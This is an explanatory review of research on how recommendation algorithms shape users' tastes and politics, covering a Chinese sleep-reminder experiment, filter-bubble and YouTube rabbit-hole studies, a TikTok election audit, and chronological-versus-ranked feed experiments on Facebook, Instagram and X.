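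*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses a campaign that one of China's largest short-video apps ran for about a week in spring 2022 to get people to go to bed. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded videos, most under thirty seconds long, telling viewers that it was late. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the app raised these videos' ranking scores for a randomly chosen tenth of its users until one had appeared in their feed.

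Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. About 18% of the first group saw a reminder, compared with 2% of the second. Use of the app between 1 and 5 a.m. rose by 14.75% in the first group, and total use rose by 2.18%. Eight weeks after the campaign, night use was still 3.6% higher. People who had not opened the app at night showed no effect.

The feeds also changed over those eight weeks. The share of recommendations that went to games was 3.9% larger than in the comparison group (about 4.07% of the feed instead of 3.92%), and the share that went to videos about books was 2.4% smaller. A viewer who saw a comedian say goodnight in May had no reason to connect that with a few extra gaming clips in June.

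Luo and colleagues believe that the system detected tastes people already had. On their account, it had rarely shown these users celebrity videos, so it had little data on whether they liked such videos. The campaign forced it to try showing them, and the users' responses changed its later recommendations. In support, the researchers found that the categories that gained most tended to be those that fans of celebrity videos had already been watching.

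This is plausible, but some of the results don't fit it well. If the system had found a hidden taste for celebrities, celebrity entertainment should have gained the most. Its share of recommendations rose by only 1.5% during the campaign and 0.6% afterwards, much less than the share for games. People who stay up later may simply see more of what the app recommends at night.

People also played a larger share of the videos they were offered, in almost every category. This could mean that the videos had come to suit their tastes, or that they had come to like more of what they saw. For people who saw a reminder only because of the boost, the estimated rise in night use is 93%. That is surprisingly large for one short video, and another platform should try to repeat the result before anyone relies on it.

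The experiment shows that a small, brief change to a real ranking system can alter feeds and behaviour for weeks, in the opposite direction to the one its designers announced, but it doesn't show that anyone wanted different things afterwards.

Even in theory, it is hard to separate discovering what someone likes from changing it. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models a consumer who learns what she likes from experiences that a company chooses for her. What she can learn depends on which things the company shows her together. For instance, if the political news she sees is always angry, she may never find out whether she likes the politics or the anger. She still learns something about her tastes, but within limits set by the company's choices.

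Researchers can also simulate users with language models. In *SimUSER* (2025), fifty simulated users saw only action and horror films and tended to rate those genres higher as the session went on. The language model may have been reproducing what people have written about repeated exposure, so the result is more a check on how realistic the simulation is than evidence about people.

A better test would randomly assign real people to different recommenders for several months, then offer everyone the same varied selection and compare their choices. If the recommenders had only been identifying existing tastes, the groups should choose alike. Lasting differences would suggest that people's tastes had changed, or at least that the groups had learned different things about themselves. In the sleep-reminder experiment, each person kept using a feed that the campaign had altered, so people did not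 choose from the same selection.

### No feed leaves people as they were

Even a perfect experiment would not settle what to compare a change in users' preferences with, because everyone's tastes change and every feed contributes to that change.

Both standards that Carroll and colleagues use have obvious faults. The first is that a person's tastes stay where they started, which the researchers themselves call very crude, since someone whose tastes never change has learned nothing. The second is a random feed, which isn't neutral either. Random recommendations caused drift in the simulation by Jiang and colleagues, and a random draw from a site full of outrage would mostly contain outrage. Carroll and colleagues chose the random feed because they couldn't observe what they wanted to know, which was how people's tastes would develop if they could see and weigh everything available.

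Krueger and colleagues would avoid the comparison by removing the system's incentive to change people. They distinguish a system with no such incentive from one with an incentive to keep people the same. A good argument could still persuade a user of the first system, while the second might hide the argument from her. This approach is attractive because nobody has to decide how tastes ought to develop. But a next-click system can narrow people's interests even without an incentive to do it, so removing the incentive doesn't guarantee a good outcome.

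### Asking people which changes they want

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that knowing what caused a change in someone's preferences cannot show whether the change is welcome. A recommender may well have caused a user's new love of opera, and the user may be delighted. Ashton and Franklin would ask users about their meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences, similar to Frankfurt's second-order desires.

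Someone can enjoy a film and wish they didn't, which makes it a guilty pleasure. People also have wishes about their future tastes. One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, because he feels he is missing out. A feed that gradually got him to enjoy mushroom recipes would change his preferences in a way he wants, and a system that penalised all changes in preferences would do him a disservice.

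Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could ask users before showing them something likely to change them, much as film ratings warn viewers about content. It could also show users the tastes it has inferred. A user who saw that she was listed as a fan of 1970s musicals could say that the interest was a one-off. Participants in a design study, *Tasteply* (2026), recognised the problem from their own feeds, where a passing interest can reshape all their recommendations. They could easily tell their lasting tastes from those tied to a particular situation.

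Asking users first would make some covert influence open, but the system would need to know how a recommendation will affect them. A forecasting model like the one Carroll and colleagues propose might predict this, at least for a long series of recommendations. The effect of any single video is probably too small to predict or to justify asking about. A company that could accurately forecast how to change each user could also use that forecast to change them without asking.

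Whether a user approves of a change in her tastes can also depend on when she is asked. Before the change, she may reject a taste she would have been glad to acquire, because she can't yet appreciate it. Afterwards, she may approve only because she has changed. For example, someone whose feed has made her contemptuous of the other political party may think she now sees those people clearly, and be grateful.

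Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender might also learn to shift meta-preferences, and so get users to approve of its other effects on them. They expect this to be harder because people's views about what they should want are more stable than their wants, but they don't say how much harder. A platform could make it harder still by recording what users say they want to become before they start using a new feed, and holding the system to those answers until users ask to revise them.

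## Do recommendation systems trap people in filter bubbles?

Simulated recommenders can narrow a user's interests to a handful of items. The best-known theory of how recommenders affect real people is a political version of this. Eli Pariser, an internet activist, coined the term "filter bubble" around 2010 and popularised it with a book and a TED talk in 2011. A filter bubble is a personalised selection that increasingly confirms a user's existing views and leaves out what challenges them. Pariser had asked friends to search Google for "Egypt" and send him the results. One friend's first page had prominent links about the revolution then under way, and another's had none. Pariser worried that users could not see this editing.

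Others tried the same thing and found much smaller differences. In 2011 the journalist Jacob Weisberg asked five people with different politics to search for terms such as "Obamacare". Their results differed only slightly, and not along political lines. Neither test involved enough people to be conclusive.

The filter bubble theory consists of three claims that need separate evidence: that people with personalised feeds see a narrow range of views, that the software causes this rather than their own choice of friends and channels, and that seeing a narrow range hardens their views. A woman whose relatives are all conservative, for example, may see only conservative posts even in a chronological feed, and she may have held the same opinions since before she had an account. Her feed would then be narrow, but no algorithm would have narrowed it or changed her opinions.

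### How much of a feed comes from one's own side

The most complete figures are for Facebook in the summer of 2020. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) analyzes data on all active adult users in the United States, obtained through a joint project between academics and Meta. A Facebook classifier gave each user a score from 0 (left-leaning) to 1 (right-leaning), and each page or group got the average score of its audience. Sources at 0.4 or below counted as liberal and those at 0.6 or above as conservative. Each friend, page or group could therefore be classed as like-minded, from the other side, or neither, relative to a given user.

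| | Everything in the feed | Political posts | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median share from like-minded sources | 50.4% | 55% | 47% |
| Users who got over 75% from like-minded sources | 20.6% | 29% | 20.6% |
| Users who got at least 25% from the other side | 32.2% | 31.7% | 26.9% |

The median Facebook user got 14.7% of their feed from the other side, less than a third of what came from their own. But most people's feeds also included many posts from other sources, and 23.1% of users got less than a quarter of their posts from like-minded sources. The figures were almost the same for people who used Facebook every day. They got 53% of their feed from like-minded sources, and 21.1% of them got over three-quarters of it from those sources.

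Facebook had 231 million monthly users in the United States, so about one in five amounts to nearly 48 million people.

These figures are based on who posted something, not on its content. A birthday photo from a Democratic cousin counts as like-minded content for a Democrat. Political posts made up only 6.9% of the median user's feed and news 6.7%, so most of what people saw from their own side had no explicit political content. Nyhan and colleagues argue that such posts can still carry political cues and reinforce a sense of belonging to one side. That is plausible, but it is a lesser concern than Pariser's, that people would never encounter the other side's facts and arguments.

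### Does the software do the narrowing?

A feed can be one-sided because of ranking or because of who the user's friends are, and the table doesn't show which. In 2015, Facebook researchers Bakshy, Messing and Adamic tried to separate the two causes by comparing the news that people's friends shared with the news the feed displayed and the news people clicked on. They concluded that ranking filtered out some news from the other political side, but that people's own choices mattered more. Their study covered only users who described themselves as liberal or conservative on Facebook, a small minority.

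González-Bailón and colleagues, who worked on the same 2020 project as Nyhan, found in 2023 that political segregation on Facebook was higher in what the feed showed people than in what they could have seen, and higher still in what they engaged with. This suggests that ranking and users' own choices both narrow the feed. The segregation was also lopsided, with a substantial part of the news reaching an almost entirely conservative audience.

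"Choice" is a slippery word here, because platforms differ in what they treat as one. Habib, Stoldt and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering the Interaction Equation*, ran experiments to see how much various actions changed the topics on a user's homepage. Reddit personalised heavily, but almost entirely according to which communities the user had joined. YouTube also personalised heavily, and there the strongest influences were the Like button and simply watching videos. On X, personalisation was low to moderate, and following an account had the most noticeable effect. (X has since rebuilt much of its ranking system.)

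A Reddit user in a filter bubble can see most of the reason in their list of subscriptions, whereas a YouTube user can unintentionally narrow the range of videos on their homepage just by letting videos play. If filter bubbles are a form of covert influence, they should be more covert on YouTube, even if both users see equally one-sided material.

### Down the rabbit hole

Critics of YouTube have made the stronger charge that its recommendations lead people step by step down a "rabbit hole" of more extreme videos. Much of the research on this concerns whether YouTube recommends such a sequence of videos and which users follow it. Liu, Baum and colleagues (2023) review this research in *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* before describing their own experiments.

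An influential early study by Ribeiro and colleagues in 2019 followed nearly six million commenters across 349 YouTube channels. People who commented on moderately radical channels were more likely to comment later on "alt-right" ones, and YouTube recommended many alt-right channels alongside the milder ones. The researchers found no direct recommendations from mainstream media channels to alt-right ones. They also couldn't tell from comments whether people followed the recommendations or would have moved to those channels anyway.

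Later audits disagree even about the direction of any slant. Haroon and colleagues (2022) simulated users with 100,000 automated accounts and argued that YouTube directed right-wing users to ideologically extreme videos. Also in 2022, Megan Brown and colleagues had real people log in to their own accounts and follow more than 20 recommendations in a row, choosing each by a fixed rule. Recommendations matched people's politics only modestly and leaned towards the centre-right for everybody, which is neither a filter bubble nor a rabbit hole. In 2023, a team at New York University Abu Dhabi reported that YouTube's recommendations in the United States leaned left. The studies ran at different times and used different accounts, clicking rules and measures of slant, so any single result of this kind deserves little confidence.

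Hosseinmardi and colleagues used a more informative design called counterfactual bots. These automated accounts first replayed a real person's viewing history. Suppose a man has watched conspiracy videos for months. A bot that watches the same videos should get the same recommendations. If the bot then switches to moderate videos while the man carries on, any difference between their recommendations must come from what each watched after the switch. According to Liu and colleagues, YouTube quickly stopped basing recommendations on the extremist history of accounts that switched. On this evidence, the man's recommendations stay extreme because he keeps watching such videos, and he could change them by watching something else.

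This is evidence against the idea that recommenders trap people, but it doesn't rule out that they help keep people in filter bubbles. The bots switched because researchers programmed them to. A person has to want to switch while looking at a homepage full of conspiracy videos, and earlier recommendations may be partly responsible for his taste for them. The experiment can show that it is possible to leave a filter bubble, but not how many people try to.

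### A feed with less to choose from

TikTok should show most clearly what recommendation software does by itself, because its For You feed plays one video after another. *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the direct agency of YouTube users, who usually pick the next video, from the indirect agency of TikTok users, who can only influence later videos by liking, commenting or sharing.

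The Abu Dhabi team that had audited YouTube also audited TikTok, and published the final version of the study, *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026), in *Nature* in May 2026. Each week from April to November 2024, the team set up 21 new accounts, each on its own phone with a faked location in New York, Texas or Georgia. On the first day, a bot on each phone watched up to 400 videos from channels that supported one party. For the next six days it watched whatever TikTok recommended. A few accounts in Georgia skipped the first stage and served as a neutral comparison. The team lost weeks of data when the Texas phones went offline and nobody was free to fix them, according to its own account of the project, *Auditing TikTok’s Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*. Of 567 attempted runs, 323 were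 usable.

Three language models classified the videos that had English transcripts, a little under a quarter of the 176,252 different videos recommended. Republican and Democratic accounts both got more content from their own side than neutral accounts did, so TikTok personalised by politics. Republican accounts received about 11.5% more content from their own side than Democratic accounts did (11.8% in the preprint and in one passage of the final paper). Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more from the opposing side than Republican accounts did.

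These figures are easy to misread. Truthout's *TikTok Algorithm Favored Conservative Content in 2024 POTUS Race, Study Suggests* told readers that Democratic accounts were more likely to see Republican posts than Democratic ones. In fact Democratic accounts still saw more content from their own side, only by a smaller margin than Republican accounts did. The percentages also appear to be gaps in percentage points. A breakdown of the partisan videos makes the difference more vivid:

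| Partisan videos from the opposing side | Democratic accounts | Republican accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Praising the other party | 2.9% | 2.3% |
| Attacking the account's own party | 14.2% | 5.8% |
| Total | 17.1% | 8.1% |

Democratic accounts were shown opposing content about twice as often as Republican accounts, and nearly all of the gap came from attacks on Democrats. Pariser's theory predicts that both sides will be enclosed in bubbles, but here one side was much more enclosed than the other. The Democratic accounts were not obviously better off, since someone who mostly sees insults from the other side doesn't learn much about what that side thinks.

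The researchers built 48 models of what TikTok would have recommended based on visible measures such as likes, comments and follower counts. None produced a skew as large as the one they observed. This doesn't show that TikTok favoured Republicans on purpose, and Ibrahim and colleagues say they can't determine the cause. Their models had no access to private data such as how long people watch each video, which may be the most important signal on an app of this kind. The starting videos also came from different kinds of account. Eight of the 12 Democratic source accounts belonged to officeholders, while the Republican ones were more often independent creators. TikTok may have treated the two kinds differently if fans of independent political creators tend to watch more partisan videos than followers of officeholders do.

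In a statement reproduced by Truthout, TikTok replied that an experiment with fake accounts "does not reflect how people actually use TikTok", and that users have more than a dozen tools to shape their feeds. The company has a point, since people skip some videos, linger on others and search for more, whereas each of these accounts passively watched whatever came up, was at most a week old, and claimed to belong to someone aged 22 to 24. But the reply doesn't explain why TikTok treated accounts that behaved alike differently depending on party. The tools also can't account for what the app shows people before they find and use them.

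The audit found no evidence that a feed becomes steadily more political around one user, but it could not test this over months because the researchers replaced every account weekly. Within a single run, political recommendations jumped after the first day and then declined, though they stayed above the neutral level. Partisan content did increase over the 27 weeks, but that trend compares new accounts in May with new accounts in October, as an election approached.

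The team also surveyed 1,008 American TikTok users about changes in their feeds over the twelve months since March 2024. Republicans were more likely to report an increase in Republican content than Democrats were to report one in Democratic content. Ibrahim and colleagues take this as a sign that users perceive the skew. But Donald Trump won the election and returned to office during those months, so people would probably have seen more Republican content under any ranking. They could therefore have formed these impressions of their feed's politics without detecting anything about the algorithm.

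### Does a narrower feed harden views?

None of the audits measured opinions, but Nyhan and colleagues did in an experiment with 23,377 volunteers. It ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, around the presidential election. For about half of the volunteers, Facebook moved all posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups as far down the feed as it could without leaving some feeds nearly empty. Participants didn't know whether their feeds had been changed.

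| Share of the feed | Ordinary feed | Altered feed |
|---|---|---|
| From like-minded sources | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| From neither side | 25.6% | 35.9% |
| From the other side | 20.7% | 27.9% |

The change cut like-minded content by about a third. More of the content that replaced it came from sources with no clear leaning than from the other side, which suggests that people's networks contain a limited number of opposing sources for an algorithm to promote. Participants also saw slightly less uncivil content and fewer posts from sources that had repeatedly shared misinformation. They spent about as long on Facebook as before.

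People with altered feeds were more likely than the comparison group to react to the like-minded posts they saw, and less likely to react to posts from the other side. An ordinary engagement-based ranking would respond to these reactions by restoring some of the like-minded posts the researchers had removed.

Attitudes barely changed. The researchers had chosen eight measures in advance, including affective polarization, extremity of views and belief in false claims. On seven of them, the groups differed by 0.03 standard deviations (SD) or less. The eighth measured whether people's votes and opinions of candidates matched their ideology. The groups differed by 0.056 SD on this measure, but in the opposite direction from what the theory predicts, since people who saw less from their own side were if anything slightly more consistent. After correction for the number of tests, none of the eight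 differences was distinguishable from chance. Nyhan and colleagues say they can rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more, which would be three points on a measure of party warmth with an SD of 25 points.

They also checked whether some groups reacted more strongly, such as people with extreme views, people with little political knowledge, and people who had previously seen the most like-minded content. None of the 272 comparisons was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. This matters for the theory because an average effect near zero could hide a large effect on people deep in a bubble. The result isn't conclusive, though, because the correction makes a modest effect in any one group hard to detect.

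The change may have been smaller than "a third" suggests. On a typical day, someone in the comparison group saw 143 like-minded posts and someone with an altered feed saw 92, or 51 fewer. If about 7% of these were political, as in the median user's feed, the experiment removed three or four political posts a day, or perhaps a few more, because the volunteers saw more like-minded politics than most users. The volunteers also had television, friends and other websites, and many people had already made up their minds about the election. This makes a result near zero much less surprising, but it also makes it harder to believe that Facebook's bubbles were driving polarization at the time.

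For ethical reasons, the experiment also only reduced like-minded content and did not test an increase. If years of one-sided posts have already hardened someone's opinions, three months of a more varied feed may not soften them, as Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge. They found no difference between newer and long-standing Facebook members, which is some evidence against a slow build-up, though it compares different people and doesn't follow anyone over time.

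### Making the bubble tighter

For an experiment, Liu and colleagues built a site that looked like YouTube and filled it with real YouTube videos. They copied the network of recommendations YouTube had made between those videos and created two versions of it. After each video, the slanted version mostly recommended videos from the same political side, while the balanced version recommended equal numbers from both sides.

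Participants first answered questions about their opinions. A week later they watched or skipped a starting video about gun control or the minimum wage, chose the next one from four recommendations, and continued this way through five videos. Then they answered questions again. Across three experiments, 7,851 people saw over 125,000 recommendations in total and took more than 26,000 actions, such as choosing, liking or saving a video.

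This experiment improves on older ones by letting people choose what to watch. Each choice determined the next set of recommendations, as on the real site, and the researchers controlled only how those recommendations leaned. When researchers instead assign everyone a partisan video, they measure its effect on many people who would never have watched it.

The slanted version changed which videos people watched and how long they stayed, but it had little effect on their opinions on the two issues, their hostility to the other side or their trust in the media. A later version of the research, with a fourth experiment and nearly 9,000 participants, again found little sign of polarization in the short term. Haroon and colleagues got a similar result in 2023, when they nudged more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users towards balanced news. The nudges changed what people watched but had no detectable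 effect on their attitudes.

Liu and colleagues deliberately made the slanted version more one-sided than YouTube was at the time, which strengthens the result. YouTube changed its system in 2019, and studies of the newer system can't show what the older one did. An experiment that exaggerates the slant can at least test what a worse recommender would do.

The experiment can't test the effect of a worse recommender over a year. Its 125,000 recommendations, divided among 7,851 people, come to about 16 each, roughly what a YouTube homepage shows at once. Participants saw them in one sitting, on one issue, on a site they knew was part of a study. The researchers say they can't exclude effects of long exposure or effects on small, susceptible groups, and that practical limits keep academic experiments from detecting very small effects.

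### People who were already looking

The people most likely to fit Pariser's description are those who already seek out extreme material. Even for them, recommendations seem to explain only part of what they watch. Chen and colleagues (2022) used browser plug-ins to record what a national sample of Americans watched on YouTube. Few watched extreme channels, and those who did tended to subscribe to them already and were more likely to hold hostile attitudes towards women. Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2021) studied the web-browsing records of a large representative sample and found that people often reached videos through links on other sites rather than through YouTube's recommendations.

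Little evidence supports the popular story that recommendations turn ordinary viewers with no interest in extremism into extremists. Someone who subscribes to an extremist channel and arrives from an extremist forum doesn't need an algorithm to find it. The recommender can still make his habit easier to maintain by supplying similar videos for as long as he watches them. It may also have introduced him to the channel before he subscribed, a possibility that Chen and colleagues' data can't exclude.

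Pariser was right that many people see far more from their own side than from the other, and that personalisation contributes to this. The evidence supports him less on the cause, because people's own networks and habits do much of the narrowing, often before any ranking takes place. It supports him least on the consequences. Several months of a less one-sided Facebook feed and an evening of more one-sided videos both left people's opinions almost where they were. Heavy use by itself doesn't put people in a different category, at least on Facebook, where daily users' feeds were barely more one-sided than everyone else's. (Experiments that replace or re-rank the whole feed test a broader question than whether the feed is one-sided, and some of them have had different results.)

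Nyhan's volunteers were adults in the middle of a presidential election, and most had settled loyalties. A bubble might matter more to a fifteen-year-old who has no party yet and gets most of her news from an app that chooses every video. None of these studies included anyone like her. The closest match is the TikTok bots, but their youngest listed age was 22, and they had no opinions to change.

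## Do ranked feeds change political attitudes?

Making feeds less one-sided barely changed people's politics, but ranking also affects how much politics people see, how hostile it is and whose posts reach them. Researchers have tested these effects in four large field experiments. The first found no change in attitudes. The other three found small changes, but not all in the same attitudes.

### Switching ranking off on Facebook and Instagram

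Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, moved a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 American election, while a comparison group kept the ranked feed. The study was part of the same collaboration between academics and Meta as the experiment on like-minded sources and ran on the same dates.

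Without ranking, people spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw fewer uncivil posts. The researchers detected no change in affective polarization, polarization over issues or political knowledge. Guess and colleagues concluded that algorithms may not be the root cause of growing polarization.

A year later, critics pointed out that the comparison group had not seen Facebook's usual feed. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) noted in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta had made 63 temporary emergency "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking during the experiment, to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible after the election. The paper on the experiment had not reported these changes.

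Bagchi and colleagues used other data released by Meta to estimate that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24% in the period after the election. The original paper reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Suppose the chronological feed had 100 units of untrustworthy content and the ranked feed had 59. If the emergency changes caused a 24% drop, the ranked feed would have had about 78 units without them, so the usual ranking would have removed only 22 units instead of 41. This estimate is rough at best, because the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently and the drop covered only a little over half of the experiment.

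The criticism is mainly about what people saw, but it also affects the result on attitudes. If Meta had made the ranked feed more reliable than usual, the two groups' feeds would have been more alike, making any effect of the usual ranking harder to detect. This may not have mattered much. UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) describes a newer paper from the same collaboration, in which removing untrustworthy sources from people's feeds did not measurably shift their beliefs. But that experiment also took place around the 2020 election, so the emergency changes may have affected it.

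*Science*, which had published the original paper, printed the criticism with a reply from the original team and an editorial, *Context matters in social media* (Thorp and Vinson, 2024). According to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, Thorp and Vinson accepted that the emergency measures may have affected the paper's conclusions. The team had conceded in the paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. Michael Wagner, the project's independent rapporteur, told the journal's editor that Facebook had publicly stated that it changed its algorithm, but that the researchers had not discussed this widely, Courthouse News reported.

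The argument then widened to include Meta's role. The company funded the study and supplied 12 of its authors, according to University College Dublin, where one of the critics works, though it had no right to approve the paper before publication. In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, two of the academic authors, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), agree that companies have too much power over data but strongly reject the charge that they let Meta control how variables in the research were coded. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* repeats the objection that none of the original publications explicitly mentioned the emergency measures.

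The critics are right that readers needed to know about the changes. The result still holds for the feed that Facebook ran in those three months, but it is weaker evidence about the feed in an ordinary year.

### Switching ranking on

Experiments that switch ranking off may miss effects it has already had. Someone who has used a ranked feed for years may have changed their political attitudes long before the experiment began, and three months without ranking may not reverse that.

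Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested both turning the ranked feed on and turning it off. In July 2023 the polling company YouGov recruited active X users in the United States, 76% of whom had been using the ranked For You feed, which is the default, and 24% the chronological Following feed. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and offered $2.50 for staying on it and answering a second survey about seven weeks later. The 4,965 people who did so made up two experiments, divided by the feed they had used before. About half of the 1,206 people who had used the chronological feed switched to the ranked one, and about half of the 3,759 who had used the ranked feed switched to the chronological one.

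The researchers worked without X's help, so the company had no say in the design. The table shows the four groups' averages at the end of the study.

| | Stayed chronological | Switched ranking on | Stayed ranked | Switched ranking off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Gave priority to issues Republicans stress | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
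| Thought the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

The issues in the second row include inflation, immigration and crime. The last row concerns Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president.

People who switched ranking on became more conservative on all three political measures than people who kept the chronological feed, but switching ranking off had almost no effect. The switch-off experiment was three times as large as the other, so a shortage of data doesn't explain its null result.

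Gauthier and colleagues also combined all the questions about policy and current news into one index, which guards against picking out a few chance results. Switching ranking on moved the index 0.12 SD in a conservative direction, with a margin of error of about 0.08 SD either way. If scores follow a bell curve, a shift of that size would move a person in the middle past about 5% of people. Switching ranking off moved the index by less than 0.02 SD, which is indistinguishable from zero.

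People's views on some issues moved closer to those of Republicans, but neither switch had a detectable effect on party loyalty or affective polarization (how much more people dislike the other party than their own). The shift seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, with little change among Democrats, but the sample was too small to test this reliably.

The participants had to select their feed themselves, so they knew which one they were using. The effect therefore can't be explained by participants not knowing that ranking existed. They may not have known which way the ranking leaned, or that their views had changed, but the study's main measures don't cover either question.

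### What X's ranking added and removed

Some participants also ran a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. A language model labelled the posts by political leaning and type of account.

| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
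| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

The average post in the ranked feed had 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. Both feeds contained more liberal than conservative posts, partly because 46% of the participants were Democrats and 21% were Republicans. But ranking increased the conservative share of political posts from 5.4% to 9.3% in Democrats' feeds, and from 52.4% to 54.2% in those of Republicans and independents.

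By far the largest political difference between the feeds is that the ranked one shows less than half as much news. The experiment can't separate the effect of this from the effect of the extra conservative posts, which headlines about the study focused on. Someone who sees fewer reports on a criminal investigation and more activists' opinions of it could change their mind even if the activists were evenly split politically.

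The tilt does not show that X set out to favour conservatives. The experiment took place after Elon Musk had bought the company, but about a year before he endorsed Trump. An earlier study found that the ranking Twitter introduced in 2016, under different owners, also prioritised right-wing content. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), thinks the attitude change may be a by-product of ranking for engagement, which happened to favour conservative posts at that time and place. Efstratiou and colleagues' reanalysis of Twitter feeds supports this explanation. It found that agitating posts and Musk's attention helped explain the extra visibility of right-leaning accounts. If Quattrociocchi is right, the same formula could push opinion to the left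 in another country.

### Accounts that stay followed

Switching ranking off does not undo the changes in political attitudes caused by switching it on. Gauthier and colleagues' explanation is that the ranked feed introduces people to accounts, which they then follow.

Suppose a woman who has always read the chronological feed switches to For You and sees a post by a conservative activist she has never heard of. She likes it and follows him. If she goes back to the chronological feed, she will still see his posts. That feed contains only accounts she chose to follow, but it doesn't show which of them she found through For You's ranking.

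The researchers checked which accounts 2,387 participants followed. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched ranking on followed conservative accounts, compared with 8.0% of those who didn't. Follows of conservative activists increased the most, while follows of liberal accounts did not detectably change. Turning ranking on also raised the share of posts from conservative accounts in people's chronological feeds, by 9 percentage points compared with people who had stayed on the chronological setting. The two groups' chronological feeds had not differed before the experiment.

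Switching ranking off did not lead people to unfollow anyone in particular. Long-time users of the ranked feed would therefore keep most of the accounts it had introduced them to, and an experiment that turned ranking off would find little effect. The same could be true of the 2020 experiments with chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram.

Gauthier and colleagues find some support for this in experiments that asked people to leave Facebook, which cuts them off from the accounts they follow as well as the ranked feed. Leaving in 2018 reduced political polarization. Leaving during the 2020 election seemed to reduce support for Trump, but this result missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

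The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it has gaps. Switching ranking on raised the share of people following conservative accounts by only 3.7 percentage points, while opinions of Trump's legal troubles and of Zelensky shifted by 5 to 7 points, so posts in the ranked feed presumably changed some people's opinions directly. If years of ranking lead people to follow conservative accounts, long-time users of the ranked feed should also follow them much more often than people who avoid it, but the shares were 9.8% and 8.0%. The two groups are small and differ in the kinds of people they contain, so this comparison is weak evidence either way.

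The researchers also never switched ranking on and then off again for a random group, which would have tested directly whether the change lasts. They infer that it lasts by combining results from two groups, one that had ranking switched on and one that had it switched off. This assumes that the second group had earlier gone through the same change as the first.

The table of attitudes offers some support for that assumption. After only seven weeks, people who had switched ranking on held attitudes similar to those of people who had used it all along. Anti-Zelensky sentiment, for example, was 40.9% in one group and 41.0% in the other.

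### Who chose the chronological feed

The effect of switching ranking on was measured only among the quarter of participants who had opted out of it before the study. These participants were slightly older than the others, more often white and college-educated, and used X more, especially for news. Gauthier and colleagues got similar results after reweighting the data to make the groups match on such characteristics, but they couldn't match them on everything. For example, people who dislike having software choose for them may react differently when it does.

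Three-quarters of the participants had already accepted the default ranked feed, so the experiment could test only how turning ranking off affected them. Nobody knows how they reacted when they first encountered a ranked feed.

The evidence that participants stayed on their assigned feed is mostly self-reported. About 85% said they had done so always or most of the time, but they had a small financial incentive to say so. The researchers could check only those who ran the extension, and 89% of them were on the right feed. Some switching back would normally shrink the measured effect, so it casts more doubt on the null result than on the positive one. Participants who had to change feeds were slightly more likely to drop out (22.7% versus 20.9%), but the researchers' checks suggest that this did not produce the result.

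All of this describes X in the summer of 2023, and the company may have altered its ranking during the experiment without telling anyone.

### Fewer hostile posts, or more

Replacing a ranked feed with a chronological one changes many things at once. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed only the ranking of posts expressing partisan animosity.

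The participants were 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X in the summer of 2024 and had at least some politics in their feeds. They installed a browser extension that rearranged the For You feed as it loaded. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. Posts that expressed at least four counted as hostile, and these made up about a tenth of what people saw.

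The extension changed nothing for the first three days, so that the researchers could measure each person's ordinary feed. It then altered the treated groups' feeds for seven days. One experiment pushed hostile posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91%. A separate experiment inserted about 11 extra hostile posts a day that matched the user's politics, which raised exposure by 23%. Each experiment had its own comparison group.

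People who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer on the 0 to 100 thermometer, and people who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. The margins of error are wide, from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees for the first result and from 0.2 to 4.8 for the second. The findings are more credible because two separate experiments moved feelings in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted.

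In short surveys inside the feed, anger also fell by 5 points out of 100 among people shown fewer hostile posts and rose by 5 among those shown more, and sadness followed a similar pattern. These emotional effects had disappeared in the survey after the experiment, which asked about the whole week. The researchers found no significant change in how long people used X or how often they liked and reposted posts.

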